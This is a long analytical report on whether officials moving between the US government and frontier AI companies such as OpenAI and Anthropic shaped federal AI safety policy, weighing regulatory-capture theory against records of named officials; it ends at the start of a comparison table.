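# Whether officials' moves into leading AI companies shaped United States AI safety policy after 2021

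## The claim, and the agencies and companies it concerns

Since 2021 the United States government has been deciding what, if anything, to ask of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Over the same period, many officials have left government for jobs at those companies, and some people have moved the other way. Critics on the left and right say these moves shaped federal AI safety policy, which covers testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them against theft and misuse, and limiting who may obtain them or the chips used to train them.

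People in the field call such a developer a frontier AI company, or lab. The dispute most often concerns OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and was founded by former OpenAI employees. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are also frontier AI companies.

### Who makes the policy

Several parts of the federal government work on AI policy. In the White House, the Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president on research and technology, and the National Security Council deals with AI as a military and intelligence matter. The president can issue executive orders that bind federal agencies, but the next president can revoke them. President Trump also appointed the venture capitalist David Sacks as "AI and crypto czar". Sacks held the post until March 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project, a progressive group that tracks ties between officials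 and industry.

The Commerce Department controls exports, including those of chips used to train AI models, and companies that break its rules face legal penalties. The department also contains the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary technical guidance for companies. NIST houses the federal AI testing centre, which the department founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and later renamed CAISSI. The centre's staff test models, often before release, under voluntary agreements with companies.

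The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, matters mainly as a customer. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year, $200 million agreement, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). A contract can settle questions that no statute covers, such as what the military may do with a model. Anthropic tried to limit the military's use of its models, and on February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, according to MRC Free Speech America, a conservative media watchdog.

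Congress could write binding national safety rules for frontier models but has so far written none. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites a count of over 150 federal AI bills proposed in the Congress of 2023 and 2024 alone. Yet in July 2026 the signatories of Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) complained that companies were building powerful systems "without legally binding standards for safety, security, transparency, or accountability". Presidents have acted without such laws. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected that the Biden administration had agreed with Britain on how to evaluate AI models, and had signed an international AI treaty, without explicit direction from Congress.

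Most federal AI safety policy therefore consists of executive orders and voluntary arrangements. The leading companies agreed in August 2026 to a voluntary review of new models, and the administration does not plan to publish the review's terms, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Export controls are the main exception. Officials first applied them to chips. In June 2026 the administration used them to temporarily restrict foreign access to a model, Anthropic's Fable 5 (Kahn, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, 2026).

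Executive orders and private agreements let a few officials decide a great deal, so one person's loyalties could matter more than they would in a statute that needs hundreds of votes. The claim is also harder to test, because these orders and agreements leave less of a public record of officials' reasons than ordinary regulation, for which agencies must usually publish a draft and answer comments.

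The main federal steps came in this order:

- January 2021: Congress enacts the National AI Initiative Act, a programme for federal AI research.
- October 2022: The Commerce Department restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China.
- January 2023: NIST publishes its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide.
- July 2023: Seven companies, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, make voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
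- October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI safety.
- November 2023: The Commerce Department announces the AI Safety Institute.
- April 2024: The United States and Britain agree to align their testing of AI models.
- August 2024: OpenAI and Anthropic sign testing agreements with the institute.
- October 2024: President Biden issues a national security memorandum on AI.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
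- June 2025: The Commerce Department renames the institute CAISI.
- July 2025: The Senate votes 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.
- July 2025: The White House publishes its AI Action Plan.
- December 2025: President Trump orders the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.
- February 2026: President Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.
- June 2026: President Trump orders officials to draft a framework for reviewing frontier models.
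- June 2026: The administration temporarily restricts foreign access to Fable 5.
- August 2026: Leading companies agree to the voluntary review framework.

### Three versions of the claim

Sacks made the best-known accusation while he was still in the White House. On October 14, 2025, he wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups, in reply to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). As Kahn summarizes the theory, Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily follow, which eliminates startups and open-source rivals. The theory concerns lobbying and public argument, not people changing jobs, and the rules Sacks had in mind were mostly state rules.

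Sacks raised the issue of the revolving door on March 1, 2026, two days after the president's order against Anthropic. He was replying to a circulating clip from December 2024, in which the investor Marc Andreessen recalled Biden officials telling him that AI would be "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government". In a post that MRC Free Speech America reproduces, Sacks wrote "True" and added that the Biden AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic "as soon as the admin was over". Andreessen funds AI startups and was describing private meetings from memory, so his account of the policy is weak evidence by itself. People who joined Anthropic after January 2025 had already finished making Biden's policy. Those jobs could have influenced the policy only if the officials expected or hoped for them while still in office, and the post contains no evidence that they did.

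Amodei answered the first accusation a week after Sacks made it. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* reported that Sacks had by then added that Anthropic positioned itself "consistently as a foe of the Trump administration". The investor Reid Hoffman had also defended the company by then (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). On hiring, Amodei wrote that every major AI company had recruited policy experts from both parties, and that Anthropic's advisory council included senior former Trump officials. On startups, he pointed to SB 53, a California law that Anthropic had supported. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei added that the company preferred a single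 national standard and had opposed the moratorium on state laws because it offered no federal alternative.

The exemption can be verified, and it is a fairly good answer to the charge that Anthropic wanted to stifle startups. It is a less complete answer for a rival just above the revenue threshold, because a company with $600 million in revenue would have the same duties as Anthropic, whose revenue Amodei put at an annual rate of $7 billion. His point about hiring answers only the charge of partisanship, since a company that recruits from both parties may gain influence with both.

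Amodei and Sacks argued about regulatory capture again in August 2026. Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller competitors, and that whether regulation leads to capture depends on its content. Sacks answered that any AI regulator would become "a DMV for AI", with models waiting for approval as drivers wait at a motor vehicle office. Kahn, who reported the exchange, sided with Amodei on this point. He conceded that large restaurant chains find food-safety rules easier to bear than small ones do, but noted that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

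The Revolving Door Project makes nearly the opposite complaint. In August 2026 it published a tracker of former senior Biden officials in the AI industry, over 100 of them by its count. *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) describes such hiring as a tool for getting what the industry wants, "from lax regulations to lucrative contracts". Its concern is mostly about the future. In *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), the group argues that the companies, already close to Trump, are "hedging their bets" by hiring people likely to hold power in a future Democratic administration. It grants that Trump's cuts to the civil service may have pushed out career officials who meant to stay, but answers that they could have found work elsewhere. The group also criticizes the Trump side, and includes Sacks on a separate list of Trump-era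 "AI villains".

Cruz is concerned with people entering government. In mid-2024 he opened an investigation into temporary appointments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), which lets a university or nonprofit place an employee in a federal agency and keep paying the salary. President Biden had ordered agencies to take more than 100 actions on AI, and the White House announced in April 2024 that they had finished on time with only 150 AI hires. Cruz inferred that outside fellows had done much of the work, and that through them technology companies were shaping policy "from the inside" for an "anti-competitive agenda", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*. The hiring figure is at most suggestive, since existing staff could also have carried out the order. He later pressed the research organisation RAND about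 its role in drafting the order, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024). The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) makes a related case about staff whom one Biden adviser brought into the White House.

### What "revolving door" and "capture" mean

Transparency International UK's *Cabs for Hire?* (2014) defines the revolving door as the movement of people between public office and private-sector jobs "in either direction". The term covers harmless moves as well as corrupt ones. The organisation credits such moves with improving understanding between officials and business, but also warns of conflicts of interest.

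Regulatory capture has a longer and more disputed history. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation, which "is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Later writers associated him with the phrase "regulatory capture", though he never used it in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler treated regulation as a product that politicians supply to firms in return for votes, money and jobs. Firms want subsidies, barriers to new competitors, burdens on substitute products and fixed prices. Sacks's charge is of this kind, with safety rules as the barrier to new competitors. Dickinson applies the same reasoning to AI in general. A few large companies have much at stake in the rules and can organise, while the public is scattered, so the companies will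 probably shape the rules that should constrain them. This prediction from theory suggests what to look for in a particular AI policy, but showing that it happened there takes separate evidence.

Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, defines capture broadly as special interests influencing any kind of state intervention, and narrowly as regulated monopolies manipulating the agencies meant to control them. He treats the revolving door as one of several channels, along with coercive pressure and lobbying with information. Under the broad definition, almost any successful lobbying counts as capture, which may be why people make the accusation so easily.

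In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss define capture more strictly, as a result or process in which an industry, through its own "intent and action", turns the regulation that governs it "consistently or repeatedly" from the public's interest to its own. This can happen in the text of the law or in the way officials apply it. A single favourable decision does not meet this definition. Nor does a rule that happens to suit the industry, because firms can benefit from a mistake, a coincidence, or a rule that also serves the public.

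Their standard of proof follows from the definition. Someone who alleges capture ought to:

1. state a model of the public interest that evidence or argument could refute;
2. show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's;
3. show that the industry acted, with intent, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

One of Stigler's examples shows why the third step matters. He found that American states set tighter limits on truck weights where railroad hauls were short, and interpreted this as protection for railroads, which competed most closely with trucks on short routes. Carrigan and Coglianese describe another explanation that Carpenter later offered. Thinly populated states have longer hauls and fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger, so a legislature concerned only with safety might have set the same limits. Carpenter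 and Moss (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter of the same book, list further reasons why policy may match an industry's wishes without capture, including ordinary representation and a real overlap between public and private interest.

Carpenter and Moss also discuss a case similar to the one at issue in AI. A telecommunications commissioner cast pivotal votes in a series of industry-friendly decisions, then left a little over a year later to become a vice president at a regulated company. They find capture plausible in that case, but add that plausibility "lies quite a distance from proof".

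In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Wallach calls the definition exceptionally demanding, because people disagree about what the public interest is, and notes that the editors name no case that indisputably meets it. Carpenter and Moss accept that they may miss real instances, but think false alarms are more common. An industry may therefore have had influence even if capture cannot be proved on their terms. Wallach also thinks the word is politically useful, because anyone who calls an agency captured can avoid having to show that its policy was bad. This criticism fits Sacks's posts fairly well, and parts of the Revolving Door Project's newsletter.

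Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that the difficulty can be avoided by treating the statutes Congress has passed as the measure of the public interest, and asking whether policy departs from them in the industry's favour. This helps little with frontier AI, because Congress has passed hardly any statutes on it. Critics therefore have to say what good policy would have been, and those making the three versions of the claim disagree. Sacks and Cruz think the companies got too much regulation, of a kind that keeps rivals out, while the Revolving Door Project thinks they are getting too little. Carpenter and Moss call the first problem "entry-barrier" capture, the kind that worried Stigler, and the second "corrosive" capture, in which firms weaken the rules that bind them. The critics could all be right, since they are talking about different policies at different times. But evidence for one version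 does not support the others, and critics can interpret the same voluntary testing agreement as either the beginning of a cartel or a way to evade regulation.

### The four premises

The claim that moves into AI companies shaped federal safety policy depends on four premises:

1. Officials moved to the companies in numbers.
2. Those who moved had made AI safety policy.
3. Policy followed the companies' wishes.
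4. The moves, or the prospect of them, caused this.

Biographies and employment records can settle the first two questions. The two are separate because a company may hire a former official for knowledge of procurement, diplomacy or chip subsidies, and because the Revolving Door Project's tracker covers chipmakers, consultancies and venture capital firms as well as the labs.

The third needs a named company and a stated wish, since the companies want different things. Anthropic opposed the moratorium on state AI laws, while OpenAI has pushed hard for federal preemption of them, according to the Revolving Door Project. Policy can also follow a company's wishes when its relations with the government are poor. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* says that many of the recommendations in the Trump administration's 2025 plan reflected the company's own submission. Soon afterward,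 Sacks, who was in the same White House, was calling Anthropic a foe.

The fourth premise makes the causal claim, and the evidence it needs depends on the direction and date of the move. An official who hopes for a job may favour a future employer while still in office. One who has already left may use contacts and inside knowledge on the employer's behalf. Someone who enters government from a company, or with a donor's funding, may write the policy in person. Tarun Chhabra, for example, served on Biden's National Security Council and later became Anthropic's head of national security. He testified in that role to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 (Chhabra 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). His move alone doesn't show whether the company influenced him, he influenced the government, or Anthropic hired him because he already agreed with it. The last possibility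 is the hardest to exclude, because it would produce the same pattern of careers and policies with no influence in either direction. To exclude it, a critic needs some reason to think that officials would have decided differently without the move or the prospect of a job.

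## How many officials moved to AI companies, and which had made AI safety policy

The largest count of moves into the AI industry comes from the Revolving Door Project, which listed 98 former senior Biden officials when it launched its tracker on August 3, 2026. Nine days later it put the total at over 100, with 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and 9 at Meta. The small increase more likely reflects further searching than new hiring. Both totals predate the tracker's September 16 revision and may be out of date.

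OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta account for 45 people, less than half of the list. The others work for a much wider range of employers, and that range depends on the group's method.

### How the tracker works

Researchers at the Revolving Door Project searched for people who had worked in the executive branch under Biden and now work for an AI company or sit on its board. They judged seniority from each person's title and scope of work, and checked employment histories against professional biographies and government records. Those checks make it likely that most of the moves took place. The total may be too low, because the search would miss people without public biographies. The group hopes to find more through freedom of information requests.

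The meaning of the total is less clear, because the group counts officials who joined any firm it thinks depends heavily on AI. That includes cloud companies, chipmakers, defence contractors, lobbying groups, startups, venture capital firms, holding companies and consultancies with AI clients. A former diplomat at a consultancy, a former White House AI adviser at OpenAI and a board member who attends a few meetings a year would each add one to the total.

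The sources also contain small inconsistencies. A heading in the group's newsletter lists three former Biden officials at Palantir, a data and defence contractor, while the text below it mentions two with national security experience. The third may have a different background, or one of the numbers may be wrong. The newsletter also gives Katrina Mulligan, now at OpenAI, the title of Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense, but Claw Times, a website that summarizes an investigation by the left-wing magazine Jacobin, describes her last job as a senior staff position advising the assistant secretary. These inconsistencies have little effect on the total, but an official's exact post matters a good deal in determining what policy they made.

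The tracker's two larger limits come from its design. It covers one administration, so it can't show whether Biden officials moved to AI companies more often than Trump officials did. It also finds officials through the AI companies they joined, so it leaves out every official who went to a university, a law firm or another industry.

### Officials from the Trump administrations

The count for Trump officials is much smaller and comes from news reports. In October 2026, the Chinese financial news service 财联社 reported in *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* that Anthropic had appointed at least two former Trump officials that year (Chris Liddell and Sihao Huang) and OpenAI at least three (Dean Ball, Thomas Lind and Peter Bowman-Davis).

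Liddell joined Anthropic's board in February 2026. He had been deputy White House chief of staff for policy coordination in Trump's first term, and before that an executive at Microsoft and General Motors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026). In the White House he helped oversee technology, economic and regulatory policy. But that term ended in January 2021, five years before he joined the board and before the government had any policy on testing frontier models. He counts as a former official at an AI company, but he is a poor example of someone who made AI safety policy and then left for a lab.

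Huang, who became Anthropic's head of frontier compute strategy in September 2026, is a closer fit. According to 财联社, he writes on his personal website that he led the AI team at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where he coordinated work on national security, science policy and semiconductors. "Compute" means the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, so his new job overlaps with his earlier work on semiconductors.

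Lind handled AI policy as head of policy and senior adviser to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, who advises the president on cybersecurity. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that Lind planned to leave. At the time, Cairncross was holding technical meetings on AI and disputing with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent which of them should lead the response to AI. OpenAI confirmed around the start of October that Lind had joined its national security policy team to work on cybersecurity and strategic risk.

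According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, Bowman-Davis was acting chief AI officer at the Department of Health and Human Services and had earlier been an engineering fellow at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. A department's chief AI officer mainly manages the department's own use of AI.

The most senior of these moves came after the October reports. On November 2, 2026, OpenAI announced that Dan Driscoll, former Secretary of the Army, would take the new role of Senior Counselor for National Security Modernization. He is to advise on how AI can strengthen national security and cybersecurity, especially among American allies. As Secretary, he ran an armed service that buys and uses technology, and OpenAI's description of his career mentions no work on rules for frontier models.

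These moves bring the total to six former Trump officials, compared with more than 100 from the Biden administration. The difference doesn't show that the companies prefer Democrats, because Biden's whole administration had left office by early 2025, while most of Trump's second administration is still in office. The Revolving Door Project also searched for Biden officials at every kind of AI firm, while the Trump count covers only officials whose moves to two companies were reported in the news.

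### Which of them had made AI safety policy

The table below lists the officials named in the newsletter, the Trump officials described above, and several others identified in other news coverage or company announcements. Some of these others were senior figures who joined OpenAI in 2024. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command, joined its board that June, Axios reported in *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board* (2024). Aaron Chatterji, the Commerce Department's former chief economist, became the company's first chief economist, and Scott Schools, a former associate deputy attorney general, became its chief compliance officer, according to McKay in *OpenAI Expands Leadership Team with High-Profile Former Government Officials*.

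The last column gives the field of the government post, which may differ from the field of the new job. A dash means the date is unknown.

| Name | Last government post | Left | New role | Field of government post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director, federal AI testing centre | Feb 2025 | Anthropic, head of Beneficial Deployments | AI safety policy |
| Ben Buchanan | White House special adviser on AI | Jan 2025 | Anthropic, outside adviser (reported) | AI safety policy |
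| Tarun Chhabra | Technology coordinator, National Security Council | Jan 2025 | Anthropic, head of national security | AI safety policy, chip exports |
| Paul Christiano | Senior technical adviser, testing centre | Still in post, Sept 2026 | OpenAI Foundation, board member | AI safety policy |
| Dean Ball | Senior policy adviser, White House science office | Summer 2025 | OpenAI, head of Strategic Futures | AI policy, including safety |
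| Sihao Huang | Head of AI team, White House science office | By Sept 2026 | Anthropic, head of frontier compute strategy | AI policy, including security and chips |
| Thomas Lind | Head of policy, Office of the National Cyber Director | Mid-2026 | OpenAI, national security policy | AI policy, cybersecurity |
| Benjamin Della Rocca | National Security Council staff | — | Anthropic | National security; part in AI policy unclear |
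| Kristine Lee | National Security Council staff | — | Anthropic | National security; part in AI policy unclear |
| Joel Meyer | Senior posts, Department of Homeland Security | — | Anthropic, head of federal civilian work | Homeland security; department's AI task force |
| Alicia Romano | Adviser on cyber and emerging technology, National Security Council | — | Meta, public policy | Technology; part in AI policy unclear |
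| Morgan Dwyer | CHIPS Program Office, Commerce Department | — | OpenAI | Chip subsidies |
| Benjamin Schwartz | Head of national security, CHIPS Program Office | — | OpenAI | Chip subsidies |
| Paul Nakasone | Head of National Security Agency and Cyber Command | Early 2024 | OpenAI, board member | Defence |
| Katrina Mulligan | Special operations policy, Defense Department | Feb 2024 | OpenAI, head of national security partnerships | Defence |
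| Sasha Baker | Defense Department; earlier or later National Security Council | — | OpenAI, national security policy | Defence |
| Dan Driscoll | Secretary of the Army | By Nov 2026 | OpenAI, senior counselor | Defence |
| Thomas Puppi | Director for cyber plans, Defense Department | — | Palantir, senior counselor | Defence |
| Jared Lang | Policy adviser, Department of Homeland Security | — | Palantir, deployment strategist | Unrelated |
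| Aaron Chatterji | Chief economist, Commerce Department | By late 2024 | OpenAI, chief economist | Unrelated |
| Scott Schools | Associate deputy attorney general | Before 2021 | OpenAI, chief compliance officer | Unrelated |
| Peter Bowman-Davis | Acting chief AI officer, health department | By Oct 2026 | OpenAI | Unrelated |
| Chris Liddell | Deputy White House chief of staff | Jan 2021 | Anthropic, board member | Unrelated |
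| Molly Montgomery | Deputy assistant secretary, State Department | — | Meta, director of public policy | Unrelated |
| Steven Schram | Various posts, State Department | — | Meta, manager of child safety project | Unrelated |

Seven of the 25 had worked on AI safety policy. Christiano had not left government when he joined OpenAI's nonprofit board, which leaves six who moved from government to AI companies. Three served under Biden (Kelly, Buchanan and Chhabra) and three under Trump (Ball, Huang and Lind). Five are employees, and Buchanan is reportedly an outside adviser.

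The number depends on who counts as having made AI safety policy. Della Rocca, Lee, Meyer and Romano held posts in which they could have worked on AI safety, and counting all four would raise the total from seven to 11. A stricter count could exclude Huang, whose responsibilities were broad and whose part in any particular safety measure isn't clear. Dwyer and Schwartz worked on chips, but their office paid companies to build factories in the United States. Unlike export controls on chips, those payments were not safety policy.

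These 25 people are also not a random sample of those who moved. Reporters tend to notice when a former AI adviser joins an AI company, so the share with a background in safety policy is probably lower among all the officials on the tracker. Of the 13 people named in the Revolving Door Project's newsletter, only Chhabra clearly has that background. The newsletter doesn't mention Kelly, who is a better example for the project's argument than most of the people it names.

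### Kelly, Buchanan, Chhabra and Ball

Kelly had the most direct role in safety policy of anyone who later joined a lab. She was an economic policy adviser in Biden's White House, and an administration official told TIME that she had been involved in developing Executive Order 14110 from the beginning. In February 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named her the first director of the testing centre. As director, she reached the centre's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic (Insurance Journal, 2025). She left on February 5, 2025, and later joined Anthropic.

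She is now Anthropic's head of Beneficial Deployments, which is not a lobbying post. According to her biography in Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*, she "works to ensure that AI benefits all humanity". That description is vague, but it suggests work on how people use AI more than on how government regulates it. Her knowledge of the centre is useful to Anthropic whatever her title, but that concerns what she could do for the company after leaving office. In office, she reached agreements with both Anthropic and its main rival, so the agreements alone give no sign that she favoured the company that later hired her.

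Buchanan, as Biden's special adviser on AI, was a central figure in the administration's AI policy, including the 2023 executive order and the national security memorandum of October 2024. He came to the White House from the Georgetown institute founded by Jason Matheny, an earlier Biden technology adviser. His current tie to Anthropic is less firmly established than Kelly's or Chhabra's. He returned to university teaching after January 2025 and has reportedly advised the company from outside. Advising a company while holding an academic post differs from working there full-time in how much of a person's income depends on the company and how freely that person can criticize it. Sacks did not make this distinction in his post about Biden's AI staff.

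Chhabra was Deputy Assistant to the President and Coordinator for Technology and National Security on the National Security Council. The Daily Beast reported his move to Anthropic in an article that presented the company as a home for Biden staff who wanted to keep opposing Trump, and noted that Kelly was already there. In government, his work included controls on the export of advanced chips to China as well as the security side of AI. Of the three Biden officials, he has the new job closest to his old one, because he speaks for Anthropic on the same questions he handled in the White House. If the worry is that a company can buy an official's knowledge of how the government thinks about a subject, his move is a better example than Kelly's.

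Sacks's claim about Biden's AI staff is therefore accurate about some of the most important people, if an outside adviser counts as staff. But these are only three people, and the Biden administration's work on AI involved the White House, the Commerce Department and many other agencies.

Ball served in the Trump White House as senior policy adviser for AI and emerging technology. The main policy document connected with his name is the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, but sources describe his role differently. A photo caption in the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) credits him as the plan's primary drafter. *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026), in the Korean newspaper Financial News, reported only that he helped draft it. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) said that he "helped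 shape" the administration's early policies. The difference matters because a main drafter can change a plan's content more easily than one contributor among several, although senior officials still have to approve the text.

The plan mainly aimed to speed up AI development, but it also gave the testing centre a role in evaluating frontier models for national security risks. Ball left soon after its publication and joined a think tank. He started at OpenAI on July 6, 2026, almost a year after the plan came out. He leads a team called Strategic Futures, which will work on catastrophic risk, AI systems that improve themselves, the labour market and relations between the labs and the government, according to Awesome Capital's *OpenAI Taps Trump's Former AI Adviser For New Strategy Role* (2026).

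In the year between leaving the White House and joining OpenAI, Ball often wrote critically about both the AI industry and the government. OpenAI may therefore have hired him as much for his writing as for his time in the White House. Ball told Axios that a frontier lab is "a new kind of institution" and that he wanted to help shape it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that the company and Ball would not always agree. Statements made when someone takes a job tend to be flattering, and they can't settle the question of motive. The long gap is better evidence, because if a job had been waiting at OpenAI, Ball would have had little reason to spend most of a year elsewhere, unless he wanted to put some distance between the two posts. The gap doesn't rule out an understanding reached while he was in office.

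### The testing centre's first leaders

A better way to find out whether people who make safety policy tend to join the companies is to start with an office and follow everyone who ran it. The testing centre is a good candidate, because it dealt directly with the labs and because its leadership in 2024 is a matter of public record. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* gives seven names:

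- Elizabeth Kelly, director
- Elham Tabassi, chief technology officer
- Paul Christiano, head of AI safety
- Adam Russell, chief vision officer
- Mara Campbell, acting chief operating officer and chief of staff
- Rob Reich, senior adviser
- Mark Latonero, head of international engagement

At least two of the seven, Kelly and Christiano, later took a post at a frontier AI company or the nonprofit that controls one. Reich, by contrast, had a professorship to go back to, because he served while on public service leave from Stanford University (Axios, 2024). Three others had not come from a lab. Russell came from the University of Southern California and Campbell from another part of the Commerce Department, according to Government Executive (2024), and Latonero had been at the White House science office. The count would be much more useful if it showed where Tabassi, Russell, Campbell and Latonero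 went next, but the tracker's search begins with AI companies, so it could find them only if they had joined one.

Christiano led research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and joined the testing centre in 2024. On September 9, 2026, he joined the board and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI (Axios, *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*, 2026). He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board.

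He did this without leaving the government. Financial News wrote that he had left the centre but was still a senior technical adviser at a Commerce Department safety office. The OpenAI Foundation, however, described him as a senior technical adviser at the centre itself, and said that in this role he would stay out of all matters related to OpenAI and all model evaluations. That is a wide exclusion, since evaluating models is the centre's main work. It should prevent him from testing models from OpenAI or its competitors while he sits on the board. It doesn't cover his work on evaluations of frontier models between 2024 and September 2026.

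It is hard to call Christiano's appointment a reward for anything he did in office, because he had earlier spent four years at OpenAI and the company already knew his work. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, posted on the internet forum LessWrong, he wrote that he did not think the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level (Christiano, 2026). He was joining, he wrote, because OpenAI could reduce that risk substantially if it acted well. In a reply to readers of the statement, he added that he had no stock in OpenAI when he joined NIST and has none now.

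Some readers on LessWrong were not persuaded. One argued that AI companies had "heavily captured" the field of AI safety, and took his appointment as a commitment not to speak honestly about them. Another thought it reasonable for some people to work inside powerful institutions, even if they can speak less freely there, while others stay independent. They disagreed about whether someone who believes the companies are dangerous should join one. On either view, he could have moved because of a conviction about AI risk that he held long before he entered government.

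### Why a departure in January 2025 proves little

Kelly, Buchanan and Chhabra all left government within about two weeks of Trump's inauguration on January 20, 2025. A change of president removes nearly all political appointees, whatever their plans. Sacks's post relied on the timing of these departures, which looks suspicious in a list of names and dates without that context.

The date on which someone leaves is evidence of an earlier job arrangement only if the arrangement made that date more likely. A Biden adviser with a secret promise of a job and one without would both almost certainly have left in January 2025, so that date is not evidence either way. The choice of employer is some evidence of the person's interests or prospects, but not of when they first considered the job.

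Career staff who left the testing centre for a lab in spring 2025 may simply have expected to lose their jobs. Fortune (2025) reported that in February the administration was preparing to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The cuts were aimed at people still on probation, which usually covers the first year in a federal job. Most of the centre's staff were on probation because the centre was so new.

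Departures in the middle of a president's term are more informative than those at the end, since the official could usually have stayed. Several people in the table left mid-term under Biden. Mulligan went straight from the Pentagon to OpenAI in February 2024, and Claw Times, again following Jacobin, reported that OpenAI hired more than a dozen people with national security backgrounds between that month and late 2024. Nakasone joined OpenAI's board and Chatterji joined its staff the same year. But these people had worked on defence or economics, not AI safety policy. The Biden officials who had made AI safety policy left at the end of his term, when almost everyone else did, so the timing of their moves is less informative.

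Ball, Huang and Lind all worked on AI policy under Trump and left while his administration was still in office. Their timing is therefore more open to suspicion than Kelly's or Chhabra's, although critics have written far more about the Biden officials. There are other explanations here too. Ball went to a think tank first, and Lind left an office whose head was losing an argument with the Treasury over who should handle AI. The high turnover also included people who didn't join a lab. By June 2026 Sacks had moved to the president's council of science advisers, and Sriram Krishnan, another White House AI adviser, was about to leave, according to Axios. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Chris Fall resigned a month later as director of the testing centre, after three months in the job.

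### The missing comparison group

The 100 former officials equal about 2.5 percent of the roughly 4,000 political posts a president fills. This comparison is rough because the tracker includes some career officials as well as appointees, more than one person may hold a post during a four-year term, and many of the 4,000 posts are too junior to qualify as senior. Dividing by the smaller number of senior officials would give a higher percentage.

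Even an accurate percentage would need a comparison, because AI companies grew very quickly in these years and would have employed more former officials for that reason alone. The comparison should show whether officials who made AI safety policy joined these companies more often than similar officials who did not. A researcher could list every senior person in the offices that worked on AI safety, find each one's next job, and do the same for comparable offices that had no dealings with AI companies. Neither the Revolving Door Project nor its opponents has published such a comparison.

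Even if the comparison showed a higher rate among safety officials, the reason could be innocent. Labs are among the few employers that need people who can test advanced models or understand the rules for exporting chips, while they and former housing officials have little reason to seek each other out. Specialists in any field tend to move between the few institutions that work on it, as Christiano did before he entered government.

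Officials also have reasons to join AI companies that are unrelated to past favours. Michelle Nie Duncan, who studies technology and national security at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told 财联社 that many see the labs as a chance to take part in something historic as the companies prepare to sell shares to the public. She added that officials who want to shape how society governs AI may have more influence inside a lab than in government. She explained the companies' interest in officials by pointing to the government's power over contracts and exports, and said the labs had learned the value of good relations with the White House from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. This supports part of the critics' case, that labs hire former officials with the government in mind. But a lab could hire officials for these future benefits without having promised anything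 to anyone in office.

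## Whether federal AI policy followed what the companies asked for

Hiring a former official may give an AI company influence, but it does not show that the company got the policies it asked for. The companies often asked for different things, so how closely federal policy matched their requests varies. The table below compares eleven federal decisions between October 2022 and September 2026 with the earlier positions of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

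### What counts as a match

The entries follow these rules:

- "Yes" means that the company had asked, before the decision, for the main thing the decision did.
- "Partly" means that it had asked for some of this, or for a stronger or weaker measure of the same kind.
- "No" means that it had asked for the opposite, or that the decision ended something it had asked for.
- "Signed" means that it joined a voluntary agreement without a known earlier request for one.
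- A dash means that it had no clear position before the decision.

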